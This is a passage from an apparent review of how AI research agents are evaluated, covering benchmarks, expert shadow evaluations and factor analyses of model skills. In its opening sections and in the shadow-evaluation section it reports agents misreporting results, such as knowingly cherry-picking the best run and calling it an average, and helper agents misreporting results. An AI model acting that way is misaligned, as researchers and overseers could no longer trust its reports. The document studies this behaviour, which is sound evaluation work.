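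Ignorance of the rules does not explain the misreporting well, because Lee and colleagues told their agents in advance that every number had to match a log entry, and Chen and colleagues told theirs not to fabricate. But an agent can accept a rule and still lack the skill to follow it across hundreds of results. Some evidence also suggests that agents misreport knowingly. In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, write-ups overstated the gains, and the agents' transcripts showed that they knew they were picking the best of many similar runs.

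Careless mistakes should weaken a paper's conclusion about as often as they strengthen it, so the direction of the errors is some evidence of whether they were careless. If 34 of 40 misattributed numbers favoured the agent's own method, carelessness alone would be unlikely to explain the imbalance. But an agent might check unfavourable numbers more thoroughly than favourable ones, as people do, which would produce the same imbalance without intent to mislead.

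A better test would remove the need for record-keeping by giving the agent software that copies values into the report directly from labelled results. If the errors disappear, the agent lacked skill at record-keeping. If it still selects the score for seed 2 and calls it an average, record-keeping was not the problem. The evaluator could also ask the agent, in a separate session with the same files, which run produced the 63.0. A correct answer would show that the agent could have reported the number properly.

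An agent's reporting errors probably also depend on its incentives. To test this, an evaluator could give an agent the nine scores from the filter project and ask for a short report. The evaluator would tell the agent in half the trials that reviewers want a strong positive result, and in the other half that an auditor will check every number. An agent that lacks the skill should make similar mistakes in both conditions, apart from those that extra care would prevent. If the errors appear mainly when reviewers want a positive result, and mostly make the filter look better than it is, then the agent can report faithfully but doesn't always do so. None of these audits varied the incentive, although the experiment would need no GPU time for training and each report would take only minutes to mark.

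## Whole research projects graded by stage and by experts

A report can accurately describe bad research. To judge the research itself, an evaluator can have an agent take a project through several stages, then score each stage against a checklist or ask experts to assess the result.

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used checklists to score agents' attempts at 461 experiments from 51 conference papers. For each experiment, the agent got the research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It had 40 minutes to design the experiment, write and run the code, and state a conclusion. A language model then compared the design, code and conclusion with the originals, and the code was run separately to see whether it worked. The table gives the results for two of the agents, in per cent.

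| Model | Design | Implementation | Code runs | Conclusion | Everything correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.0 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 13.4 | 0.4 |
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 21.0 | 0.5 |

Both models are long out of date, but the gap between the last column and the others is a reason to read stage scores with caution. The gap exists partly because design and implementation earn partial credit, while the last column counts only experiments with no faults. But some agents also earned credit for writing a plausible design and code without ever running the experiment. An agent that never trains a model could also match the paper's conclusion by luck, for example by guessing that filtering web text helps. Kon and colleagues found that scores varied less when they counted a conclusion only if the design behind it was also correct.

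### Requests from the middle of real projects

Tasks in EXP-Bench start from a tidy copy of a finished project, while those in *ARE-bench*, published in November 2026, start from unfinished projects. Its 75 tasks come from requests that recruited researchers had made to AI agents while working on their own projects. For each task, the agent gets the request and the project's files as they were just before it, including outdated drafts and failed attempts. It also gets a summary of the earlier requests that still apply, about ten on average.

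The agent never sees the checklists, which average 16 items per task and contain 1,173 items in total. The items describe outcomes rather than methods, so an agent can pass with a different solution from the researcher's. Some items restate the request, and others cover what a competent researcher would infer from the project. Not all the projects are in machine learning; one task involves revising a review article on a form of cell death.

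*ARE-bench* reports two scores:

item score = average over tasks of (items passed ÷ items in the task)

task score = tasks with every item passed ÷ all tasks

An agent that passes 15 of 16 items on one task and all 16 on another has an item score of 97% and a task score of 50%. Seven models attempted every task three times.

| Model | Item score (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.7 | 66.2 |
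| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.2 | 56.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 89.3 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 85.5 | 37.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 86.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.3 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7 | 25.8 |

Most failed attempts missed only a few items. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, failed 76 of its 225 attempts but missed only one or two items in 47 of them. Attempts rarely failed because they left something out altogether. For every model, at least 85% of failed attempts included something incorrect, whereas most attempts passed all the items that checked for completeness.

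The item score is a fair guide to how much help the agent gives if the researcher will notice a missing item in a minute and ask for a fix, but the task score is a better measure if nobody will check the work. In the filter project, one wrong line in the data-loading code was enough to ruin the result. Neither score distinguishes a fatal error from a trivial one, because every item counts the same.

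GPT-6.1 Sol's lead over Opus 5.5 is also uncertain. With 75 tasks, a task score near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way, and repeating the same tasks doesn't remove the error that comes from the choice of tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol also ran in different agent software from the other six models.

### Which stages were hardest

Each checklist item belongs to one of seven stages. A task passes a stage if it passes all its items for that stage. Most tasks have items in several stages.

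| Stage | Tasks | Items per task | Average stage score, seven models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 26 | 4.3 | 77.7 |
| Design | 41 | 6.5 | 59.5 |
| Data and environment | 20 | 2.3 | 86.4 |
| Code | 32 | 6.8 | 71.3 |
| Execution | 33 | 5.2 | 57.4 |
| Analysis | 34 | 2.7 | 71.2 |
| Writing | 31 | 8.6 | 61.9 |

Execution and Design have the lowest averages, and both are among the three hardest stages for every model. In one Design failure, GLM-5.3-Flash planned a comparison of several methods and recorded how much computing power each one used, but included no rule for giving them equal computing budgets, so a method could win simply by using more.

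Execution here includes running scripts, finding out why an experiment failed, fixing it, and recommending when to stop. Much of what the filter project called debugging therefore counts towards Execution rather than Code, which helps explain why models that write code well can still score badly on Execution.

The stage averages aren't directly comparable, because a stage with more items per task offers more chances to fail. Analysis has a much higher average than Design, but a typical task has fewer than three Analysis items and more than six Design items. If items failed independently, which is only a rough assumption, the averages would imply a pass rate of about 88% for a single Analysis item, 90% for an Execution item and 92% for a Design item. Analysis would then be the hardest stage. Execution is near the bottom either way, but Design looks like a special weakness only when whole stages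 are compared.

The samples are also small. Opus 5.5's lead on Design and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's lead on data and environment each amount to about one task. Kimi K3's profile is more striking, with third place on Code (74%) and last place on Writing (47%). Testing whether such profiles reflect separate skills requires the correlations between stages, which can't be worked out from averages.

### Requirements that nobody repeats

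A researcher who asks for a repair rarely restates every decision already made in the project. To test how much this matters, *ARE-bench* rescored the same work with shorter checklists. It first counted only the items from the stated deliverables and general professional standards, then added those from earlier requests and the project's files.

| Model | Deliverables and general standards (%) | With project history and files (%) |
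|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.3 | 40.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 69.3 | 31.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 69.8 | 28.4 |

The three models look equally good on the shorter checklist, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is well ahead on the longer one. Testing them only on self-contained requests would not have revealed this difference.

A task's score can only go down when its checklist gets longer, and adding the same number of ordinary items would have lowered it too, so the fall doesn't prove that project history is harder than the rest. A fair comparison would remove random sets of items, each as large as the history set, and check whether removing the history items raises the score more. The makers also chose to show these three models because they scored similarly on the short checklist, which makes the later spread look larger.

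One task shows what an agent can get wrong while appearing to succeed. A researcher was trying to reproduce CylindFormer, a method that finds a camera's position by matching its photograph to a 3D scan of the scene. Training had started, but part of the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) was stuck at zero, and each step took about 28 seconds. The researcher asked for a fix that kept to the paper's method.

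Two attempts got training running again, with a loss above zero and weights that changed. One passed all 20 items. The other passed 16 because it had altered the method in four places. For example, in the paper, a patch of the photograph and a patch of the scan match only if they overlap by more than 30% in both two and three dimensions, but the altered version used a single measure of overlap. It also replaced the distance between patches' features with the squared distance, but kept the paper's thresholds of 0.1 and 1.4. On the original scale, these equal √0.1 ≈ 0.32 and √1.4 ≈ 1.18, so training pushed the model towards a different target.

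Running the code or looking at the loss would not have shown the difference between the two repairs. Nobody measured whether the alterations made the final model less accurate. If they didn't, the altered version might be fine for someone who wants a working system. But anyone who published its results as a reproduction of CylindFormer would still be misreporting them, probably without knowing it.

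### The judge's strictness

GLM-5.3 marked nearly all the checklists, one item at a time. Models from DeepSeek and Qwen also marked 9,874 of the same items, to test how much the choice of judge matters. These two agreed with each other on 93% of the items. When they disagreed, DeepSeek's model was almost always stricter. It passed 82% of the items overall, compared with 88% for Qwen's.

Six points can matter because one failed item fails a whole task, so a slightly stricter judge could lower the task scores a lot. The ranking of models is more robust than the 66.2% figure. On 20 tasks that all three judges had marked, GPT-6.1 Sol came first under each judge, and most of the changes in order were between neighbouring models.

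Independent human marking would show which judge is right, but the makers leave that to future work. While building the tasks, they had task authors check every failed item from trial runs. That would catch an overly harsh judge more easily than an overly lenient one, although they also checked that fabricated work scored clearly worse than real attempts.

### Tasks that people find easy

Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Act As a Real Researcher*, avoided the problem of model judges by using tasks that a script can grade. They asked researchers, from undergraduate interns to senior PhD students, to recall where AI agents had failed them and to build tasks around those experiences. The resulting benchmark, AARRI-Bench, has 82 short tasks at the level of a research intern. Almost all take an agent less than ten minutes, so they test individual judgments rather than the ability to sustain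 a project.

Claude Opus 4.7 running in Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately simple program, passed 56 of the 82 tasks (68.3%), the most of any of the 16 combinations of model and agent software. The same model passed 53 and 51 tasks in two programs that were more elaborate. Its score varied with the software, but a difference of five tasks could easily be chance.

In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript and its data. The data are fabricated, as shown by results that all end in the same decimal digit. Opus 4.7 detected this when run in Claude Code but missed it in another program, Hermes Agent, where it listed many smaller problems instead. No other combination of model and program detected it. A checklist that gave credit for each reasonable criticism would have rated the Hermes review quite highly, even though the review missed the fabrication, the only problem that mattered.

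Wang and colleagues divide the tasks into four categories, two of which help compare judgment with engineering. "Mindset" tasks involve independent thinking, such as disagreeing with an instruction or recognising a dead end, while "hands-on" tasks involve coding, data processing and setting up experiments. The best combination passed 10 of 13 mindset tasks and 8 of 14 hands-on tasks, and 15 of the 16 combinations scored lower on hands-on tasks than on mindset tasks.

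That seems to contradict the common view that agents are better at engineering than at thinking. But contributors picked tasks because agents had struggled with similar work, so the hands-on tasks may be harder examples of their kind. Tasks collected this way help find weaknesses but are a poor basis for comparing them. The claim that people find these tasks easy also rests mainly on the contributors' judgment, since the main results include no human scores.

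### Two unpublished research questions

A checklist works only if someone can describe a good outcome beforehand, which is often the hardest part of working on an open research question. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but conference decisions are noisy. When two committees at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, reviewed the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the ones that were accepted.

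In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a team led from Princeton University used a method it calls shadow evaluation. The team took papers that were not yet public, gave an agent each paper's central question, and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had spent months on the same problem.

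One question was whether changing a language model's weights can adjust each of its personality traits separately, along its own scale. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when TabPFN or a similar model, which makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The alarm had to work before anyone knew the right answers for that data, and it had to use some special feature of these models.

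The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in an open-source program called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, GPUs, web access, and $3,000 for model use. It could also start helper agents and get reviews of its drafts from other AI systems.

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute gave the personality paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the TabPFN paper 1, a "strong reject". Both thought the agent had chosen its data and experiments badly, and they found the writing hard to follow. Africa gave the personality paper 3 out of 4 for originality, and he was surprised by its finding that training a model on only the style of harmful answers didn't make its behaviour harmful more generally.

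The engineering was much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem they met, including a missing directory that kept crashing four rented GPU machines. The team had to repair one bug in OpenClaw. In advance, the team had surveyed twelve collaborators, and nine of the eleven who answered a question about likely failures had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

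The team also found no hidden or invented experiments in the agents' final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent caught the error each time.

### How the projects went wrong

Both agents started with ideas that the reviewers thought sensible and similar to their own early attempts, but ran into trouble when they tested them. In the personality project, the agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. After five hours it had some encouraging results from one method, and it never tried the other two. Its main claim then failed an early test, and it wrote mostly about what didn't work. Africa said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

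In the TabPFN project, the agent dropped all six of its approaches within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left before the original deadline. It had tested them mainly on real datasets that it had altered. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model offer no advantage. Nguyen said his own experience confirmed the individual failures, but a few unsuccessful attempts can't show that nothing would work. The report on the filter project overreached in the same way.

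The AI reviewers had told the agents much of this. One review of the TabPFN draft pointed out that six failed signals don't establish there is no advantage, and a review of the personality draft complained that the traits were hand-picked, as Africa did later. The agents added caveats and extra checks but didn't change the data or start again. Their own review process never recommended acceptance, but both papers deserved rejection, so these reviews don't show that the AI reviewers could recognise a good paper.

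Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, which was enough to start again. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the latest draft.

The team then repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, and this agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, which needs a different remedy. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began to write. It found a dataset in which the change over time was real, but its experiments were again too small to test the main idea adequately.

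### Whether the verdicts were fair

Two questions are far too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research. The team chose them to resemble good conference papers, whereas much of the work at AI companies may consist of smaller steps towards a clear target. Newer models might also do better on these questions, since Opus 5.5 did far better than Opus 4.8 in *TasteVal*.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which may have made them harsher. They had also answered the same questions themselves and might have preferred papers that resembled their own. Africa's review shows a trace of this preference when he notes that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", although he adds that he wouldn't say so in a real review. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team, is also an author of the original TabPFN paper.

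The main objections don't seem to depend on any of this. The agent in the personality project trained a model on cheerful text, then counted words from a list of cheerful words to measure whether the model had become more cheerful. Any reviewer could see that this measure might detect a change in vocabulary rather than personality. The AI reviewers, who had no competing paper to defend, raised the same objection.

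It is harder to tell how low a score of 1 or 2 is, because the experiment had no human comparison and conference reviewers also reject many papers by people. The scores would be much easier to interpret if they came from experts who had worked on neither paper and who reviewed the human and AI answers to each question without knowing which was which. The team has released its reviews and the logs it can make public, and invites other experts to assess the work.

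The task may have encouraged some of the failures, because the agents had to produce a paper and had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A researcher whose ideas had all failed might have told a supervisor and asked for another problem. The core team also says that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, and that this could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs.

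### What checklists and experts each reveal

Checklists are better at locating faults. The CylindFormer checklist identifies the four places where the method changed, and someone could use it to correct the code or compare fifty agents. But using it assumes that the repair was worth making.

An expert can make that broader judgment, and can object to a fault that nobody thought to list, but it is much harder to tell from the expert's verdict which skill was missing. Africa and Nguyen comment on experimental design, analysis and communication, but they read finished papers, where a bad choice of data could reflect poor judgment or a lack of effort. The team had to read the logs to learn when each idea was dropped, and even then its members disagreed about the cause. Some blamed a lack of creativity, and others thought the agents had become locked into an early belief. An agent that persists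 with a bad approach may be unable to think of a better one (ideation) or may fail to see that it should abandon the one it has (prioritization).

Both kinds of evidence suggest that models often design experiments badly even when they can write the code. Execution was among the weakest stages in *ARE-bench* but a strength in the shadow evaluations. This apparent conflict arises partly because they measure different things. *ARE-bench* counts misdiagnosed experiments as execution failures and fails a task for one wrong item, whereas an agent in the shadow evaluations has six days and can crash repeatedly but still get credit if everything is running at the end.

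Opus 4.8 came close to the best human attempts in *TasteVal* on problems with a clear metric, but in the shadow evaluations it was weak at choosing data, deciding what would count as an answer, and knowing when to start again. When a task supplies the data and the metric, the agent doesn't have to make most of those decisions, so these weaknesses may not affect its score.

A rediscovery test is a compromise between a checklist and an expert's verdict. The agent has to come up with a method itself, but the evaluator can compare its answer with a known one instead of relying on taste. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could rediscover a training method that people had already found. Such a test is fair only if the model didn't learn about the method in training, which is harder to ensure once the method is public. It also gives no credit for a different and better answer, like tests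 that match proposed ablations against those in a paper.

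## Statistical studies of whether research skills are distinct

If designing experiments and writing code are different skills, some models should be good at one and poor at the other. Some models do score unevenly across skills on graded projects, as Kimi K3 does in *ARE-bench*. But one model's uneven scores could be due to chance, so researchers look for patterns across many models. Their main tool is factor analysis, which explains the correlations between test scores using a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors.

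### Factors and loadings

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. Four of the tests had these correlations:

| | Word problems | Statistics and algebra | US history | European history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | | | |
| Statistics and algebra | 0.80 | 1 | | |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 | |
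| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 1 |

Suppose that a single factor, general ability, affects all four. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If nothing else connects two tests, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. For the first three tests, with loadings *a*, *b* and *c*, this means:

*ab* = 0.80, *ac* = 0.67, *bc* = 0.78

So *a* = √(0.80 × 0.67 / 0.78) ≈ 0.83, and similarly *b* ≈ 0.97 and *c* ≈ 0.81. The square of a loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for. Here the shares are 69%, 93% and 65%, an average of 76%.

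That is weak evidence for a general ability, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. The fourth test, European history, provides a check. Its correlations with the two maths tests imply a loading of about 0.82, so its correlation with US history should be about 0.82 × 0.81 ≈ 0.66. The observed correlation is 0.97. The history tests share something that the maths tests lack, which could be knowledge of history or skill at reading the long passages that fill both tests. An analyst can add a second factor to account for it, but these four tests can't show what it is.

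Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. In parallel analysis, they generate random data for the same number of models and tests, and keep only the factors that are larger than their counterparts in the random data. Ilić and Gignac cite an estimate that this method picks the wrong number of factors about a quarter of the time. In their own data, it indicated one factor even though a one-factor model fitted poorly.

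With two or more factors, the correlations no longer determine the loadings either. The four tests could reflect a general ability plus a history skill, or a maths skill and a history skill that tend to go together. Rotating the factor axes converts one description into the other without changing how well it fits the correlations. So whether research ability is one general ability with some extras or several related skills can be partly a matter of description.

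### From whole tests to single questions

Item response theory applies similar reasoning to individual questions. A common version gives the probability that a model with ability *θ* answers a question correctly:

*p* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*α*(*θ* − *β*)))

Here *β* is the question's difficulty, *α* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and *c* is the chance of guessing right. On a four-option question, *c* is 0.25. With *α* = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right 62.5% of the time, and a model whose ability is two units above the difficulty is right 91% of the time.

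Because the curve flattens at the top, equal gains in percentage points don't represent equal gains in ability. On a test where guessing doesn't help, going from 95% to 97% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 63%. Ordinary factor analysis treats the second gain as more than six times as large, which can distort the factors when some tests are nearly saturated.

The theory can also cover several abilities at once. The usual method adds a model's abilities together, weighting them separately for each question, which implies that excellent coding can make up for poor experimental design. That would be wrong for a task that fails if any one skill is missing, such as the filter project with its data-loading bug.

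### Three factors, or one general factor

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. They chose three factors, using a rule that balances fit against simplicity, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. The factors accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, respectively.

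They called the fit "somewhat poor", which is expected with barely more models than tasks. The language modelling factor may also be partly a product of the scoring. The three tasks with the highest loadings on it all measured, in the same unit, how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Campbell and Fiske's problem applies here too, because a factor can represent a shared method instead of a shared skill.

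The factors' relationship to training is better evidence that the abilities are separate. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). If both factors measured only general ability, the two scores should have risen or fallen together. The models also differed in other ways, so instruction training may not have been the cause.

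Ilić and Gignac expected four factors, but their four-factor model gave impossible results, including negative variances. They settled on a model with a general factor, which accounted for 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. The average correlation between their tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 between intelligence tests taken by people.

The tests were not very diverse, however. Nine of the twelve came from one exam collection, MMLU, and composite scores on ethics and health questions correlated at 0.98. Oddly, the lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary maths questions. Ilić and Gignac had classed one as quantitative reasoning and the other as mathematical accomplishment, so the low correlation might seem to confirm that these are distinct.

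Short tests are noisy, though, and noise lowers correlations. The two sets had 51 and 41 questions, with reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.87. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, which gives 0.35/√(0.74 × 0.87) ≈ 0.44. Noise therefore explains only part of the gap, and the rest may come from which questions ended up in which set. If two sets of elementary maths questions can correlate this weakly, a low correlation between a test of experimental design and a test of analysis would be only weak evidence that the two skills are distinct.

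The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues let their factors correlate and found correlations between 0.22 and 0.51, which another analyst could have summarized with a general factor.

### What newer benchmarks add

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single general factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Two of the benchmarks test skills fairly close to the implementation part of research. SciCode, which tests writing code for scientific problems, had a loading of 0.92 on the general factor, and Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, had a loading of 0.83. The factor therefore accounts for about 85% of the variance in SciCode scores (0.92² ≈ 0.85) and about 70% in Terminal-Bench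 scores. The rest is a mixture of noise and specific skill, and one test of each kind isn't enough to separate them.

Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and compared them in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. (A note on the method reverses the two numbers, presumably by mistake.) Tests of the same kind of skill agree slightly more than tests of different kinds, which is weak evidence that the categories reflect real differences in skill. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, so individual correlations can be far off.

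Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* made a finer analysis using a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of test scores that capture the most variance. The largest component had positive weights on all the main benchmarks and captured about half of the variance. The second captured barely more than it would in random data. Models scored high on this second component if they were better at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and worse at visual tasks and advanced maths than their general level would suggest.

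The five models with the highest scores on this component were all versions of Claude. The component may therefore reflect Anthropic's training priorities rather than a natural division between skills. If one developer trained heavily on debugging and another on mathematical ideas, the same analysis might find a "debugging versus ideas" dimension, which would disappear if the developers changed their priorities. Such a dimension would still show that training can improve the skills separately.

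Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, compared six possible structures of ability using over 4,000 models and six benchmarks. They preferred one with a general factor and an additional factor for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this structure scored 0.95 at predicting held-out answers, compared with 0.90 for a general factor alone. A structure with six unrelated abilities also scored 0.95 but reproduced the correlations less well, so good predictions are evidently not enough to identify the right structure.

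Hardy and colleagues also shuffled questions randomly between benchmarks and refitted the structures, and the more flexible ones still fitted well. Researchers who divide research tasks into seven components and find that a seven-factor model fits should therefore run the same control, because seven arbitrary groups might fit nearly as well.

### Comparing old models with new ones

We would expect a strong general factor if all research skills came from one ability, but it would also appear if the skills were unrelated and newer models were better at all of them. The scores below are invented.

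| Model | Experimental design | Debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Old A | 20 | 30 |
| Old B | 25 | 25 |
| Old C | 30 | 20 |
| New D | 70 | 80 |
| New E | 75 | 75 |
| New F | 80 | 70 |

Among the three old models, those better at design are worse at debugging, with a correlation of −1. The same is true among the three new models. Across all six, the correlation between the two skills is 0.95.

Real datasets often mix model generations like this. Epoch AI points out that METR's time-horizon results cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5. Almost any test would rank those two the same way.

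One remedy is to control for release date statistically. If *r*₁₂ is the correlation between two tests, and *r*₁ₜ and *r*₂ₜ are their correlations with the date, the correlation that remains after removing the linear effect of date is:

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ₜ*r*₂ₜ) / √((1 − *r*₁ₜ²)(1 − *r*₂ₜ²))

Suppose two research tests correlate at 0.80, and each correlates at 0.85 with release date. After controlling for release date, the correlation between the tests is (0.80 − 0.7225)/(1 − 0.7225) ≈ 0.28, so most of the original correlation came from progress over time.

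Controlling for release date can also remove part of a real underlying ability, if newer models are better because developers have improved that ability. The result shows how the skills relate among models of the same age, but doesn't explain why newer models are better at everything.

Model size also explains part of the correlation between tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns studied 4,395 models on 19 language tasks. Removing the part of each score that size predicted lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Hardy and colleagues found that size mainly affects the general factor. A tenfold increase in size came with a rise of 1.05 units in that factor and 0.52 in the factor specific to MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge. The factors specific to the other five benchmarks changed by between −0.08 and 0.13.

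Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is a proxy for size. An ordinary factor model of his data had one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variance the tasks share. His own model, which includes size and uses a curve like the one in item response theory, had three substantial factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%.

His other results undercut this argument. When he used the curve but left size out, the split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor evidently split because of the change of scale, not because the model took size into account. After he controlled for size, the largest component of the correlations was still big, at 49% of the total variance, down from about 62%. His model's estimates predicted held-out tasks better on average than a rival method's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

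### Comparing models from one period

Researchers can avoid some of these adjustments by comparing only models released at about the same time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) grouped models by period and analysed four benchmarks in each period.

| Period | Models | Variance in largest component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
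| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that skills began to separate when developers started training models to reason at length, but says that four models are too few to confirm this. They are too few even to suggest it, because so few data points always line up to some extent. If four models had completely unrelated scores on four tests, the largest component would still contain about 60% of the variance on average. The 64% is therefore compatible with no general factor, but a sample this small could also produce it by chance if the general factor were still strong.

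A genuine fall in the correlations would be ambiguous too, because models from one period differ less in ability. Suppose each of two tests measures the same general ability plus some unrelated noise. The correlation between them is:

variance of ability ÷ (variance of ability + variance of noise)

If the noise has variance 1 and ability has variance 4 across all generations, the correlation between the tests is 4/5 = 0.80. If ability has variance of only 1 within a single generation, the correlation falls to 1/2 = 0.50, even though the tests still measure the same thing.

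A study limited to one period needs at least two tests of each skill. For example, two debugging tests might correlate at 0.50. If a debugging test also correlates at 0.50 with a design test, there is no sign that the skills are distinct. A correlation of only 0.20 with the design test may be such a sign, but without the second debugging test, a researcher has nothing to compare it with.

### Overlapping tasks and training on everything at once

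Even models of the same age and size could show a general factor without having a single underlying ability, because the tests may overlap in the skills they require. Suppose each research test draws equally on ten small, unrelated skills, such as reading Python, following a long instruction or noticing an odd number in a table. If two tests share six of their ten skills, their scores will correlate at 6/10 = 0.60. Most tests of AI research agents require the agent to read files, run commands and keep track of a long task, so some correlation between components is almost guaranteed.

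Developers also improve many skills in the same training run. Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general component in its data, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each skill takes separate work, but developers do that work for all of them because customers want them all.

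A developer who trained models only on coding could expect them to get better at experimental design too in a deep world. In a contingent world, someone would have to build training tasks for experimental design, which are much harder to grade automatically than coding tasks.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something so unusual that developers are unlikely to have trained for it, and checking whether the scores correlate with general capability. One of Haznitrama and colleagues' tests comes close to this. They gave ten models visual puzzles from a type of intelligence test in which the test-taker completes a pattern of shapes. Accuracy had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. But with only ten models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. Three of the ten also did about as well as guessing, so there was little real variation in accuracy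 that could correlate with general capability.

Training models to change one skill would be more informative than waiting for an unusual test. In observational data from Hardy and colleagues, models set up to follow instructions in a chat scored 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark, but 1.03 units lower on the factor specific to MuSR, a test of informal reasoning. This fits the contingent view, though the training was not randomly assigned.

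### Seven models in ARE-bench

The stage scores in *ARE-bench* are closer to research components than anything in these factor analyses, so it is tempting to correlate them. Rank correlation suits a small table because it uses only the order of the models:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. For seven models, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/56.

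Kimi K3 ranked third on Code and seventh on Writing, a difference of 4 places, which adds 16 to the sum of squared rank differences. The other six models ranked 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on Code, and 1 to 6 on Writing. Even if they are in the same order on both stages, four of them differ by one place, which adds another 4. The sum is therefore at least 20, so the Spearman correlation between the two stages is at most 1 − 20/56 ≈ 0.64.

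Suppose two other stages rank the seven models identically, except that two separate pairs of neighbours are swapped. The sum of squared rank differences is then 4 and the correlation is 0.93. One might conclude that those two stages measure nearly the same skill, while coding and writing are fairly distinct.

Seven models are too few to support that conclusion. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.64 runs from about −0.2 to 0.94, and for 0.93 it runs from about 0.58 to 0.99. Most of the second interval lies inside the first. The result also depends heavily on Kimi K3. Without it, the correlation between Code and Writing could be 1.

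The ranks are also uncertain. Kimi K3's 47% on Writing comes from 31 tasks, so its margin of error is about 18 points either way. Comparisons with other models are probably somewhat more precise, because all of them attempted the same tasks, but replacing a few tasks could still have moved Kimi K3 up several places.

The stage scores also come from the same tasks. An agent that misunderstands a request may plan the wrong experiment, run it and then describe it, losing marks at three stages for one mistake. This makes the scores more strongly correlated than the underlying skills. A high correlation between Design and Execution could mean that planning and running experiments are one skill, or just that a bad plan also lowers the Execution score.

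### What a sufficient study would need

None of these factor analyses tested abilities such as experimental design, prioritization and analysis separately. A study that did would need at least fourteen tests, two for each of the seven components in the filter project. One test of each component could be a short exercise on that component alone. The other could be one stage of a longer project, scored separately, with a different project for each component so that one mistake doesn't affect several scores.

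Fourteen tests have 91 pairwise correlations. Seven are between the two tests of the same component, which use different methods. Another 42 are between different components tested by different methods, and the remaining 42 are between different components tested by the same method. Researchers could compare the three groups as Campbell and Fiske did. For example, if the average correlation was 0.70 for the same component and 0.40 for different components tested by different methods, the components would be at least partly distinct.

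Having enough models is the hardest requirement to meet. With fifty models, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.82, which is just about narrow enough to distinguish it from 0.40 but far too wide to distinguish it from 0.60. The models would also have to be reasonably independent. Hardy and colleagues warn that many entries on the public leaderboard they used are modified copies or mixtures of a few original models, so thousands of entries contain much less information than the same number of independent models would.

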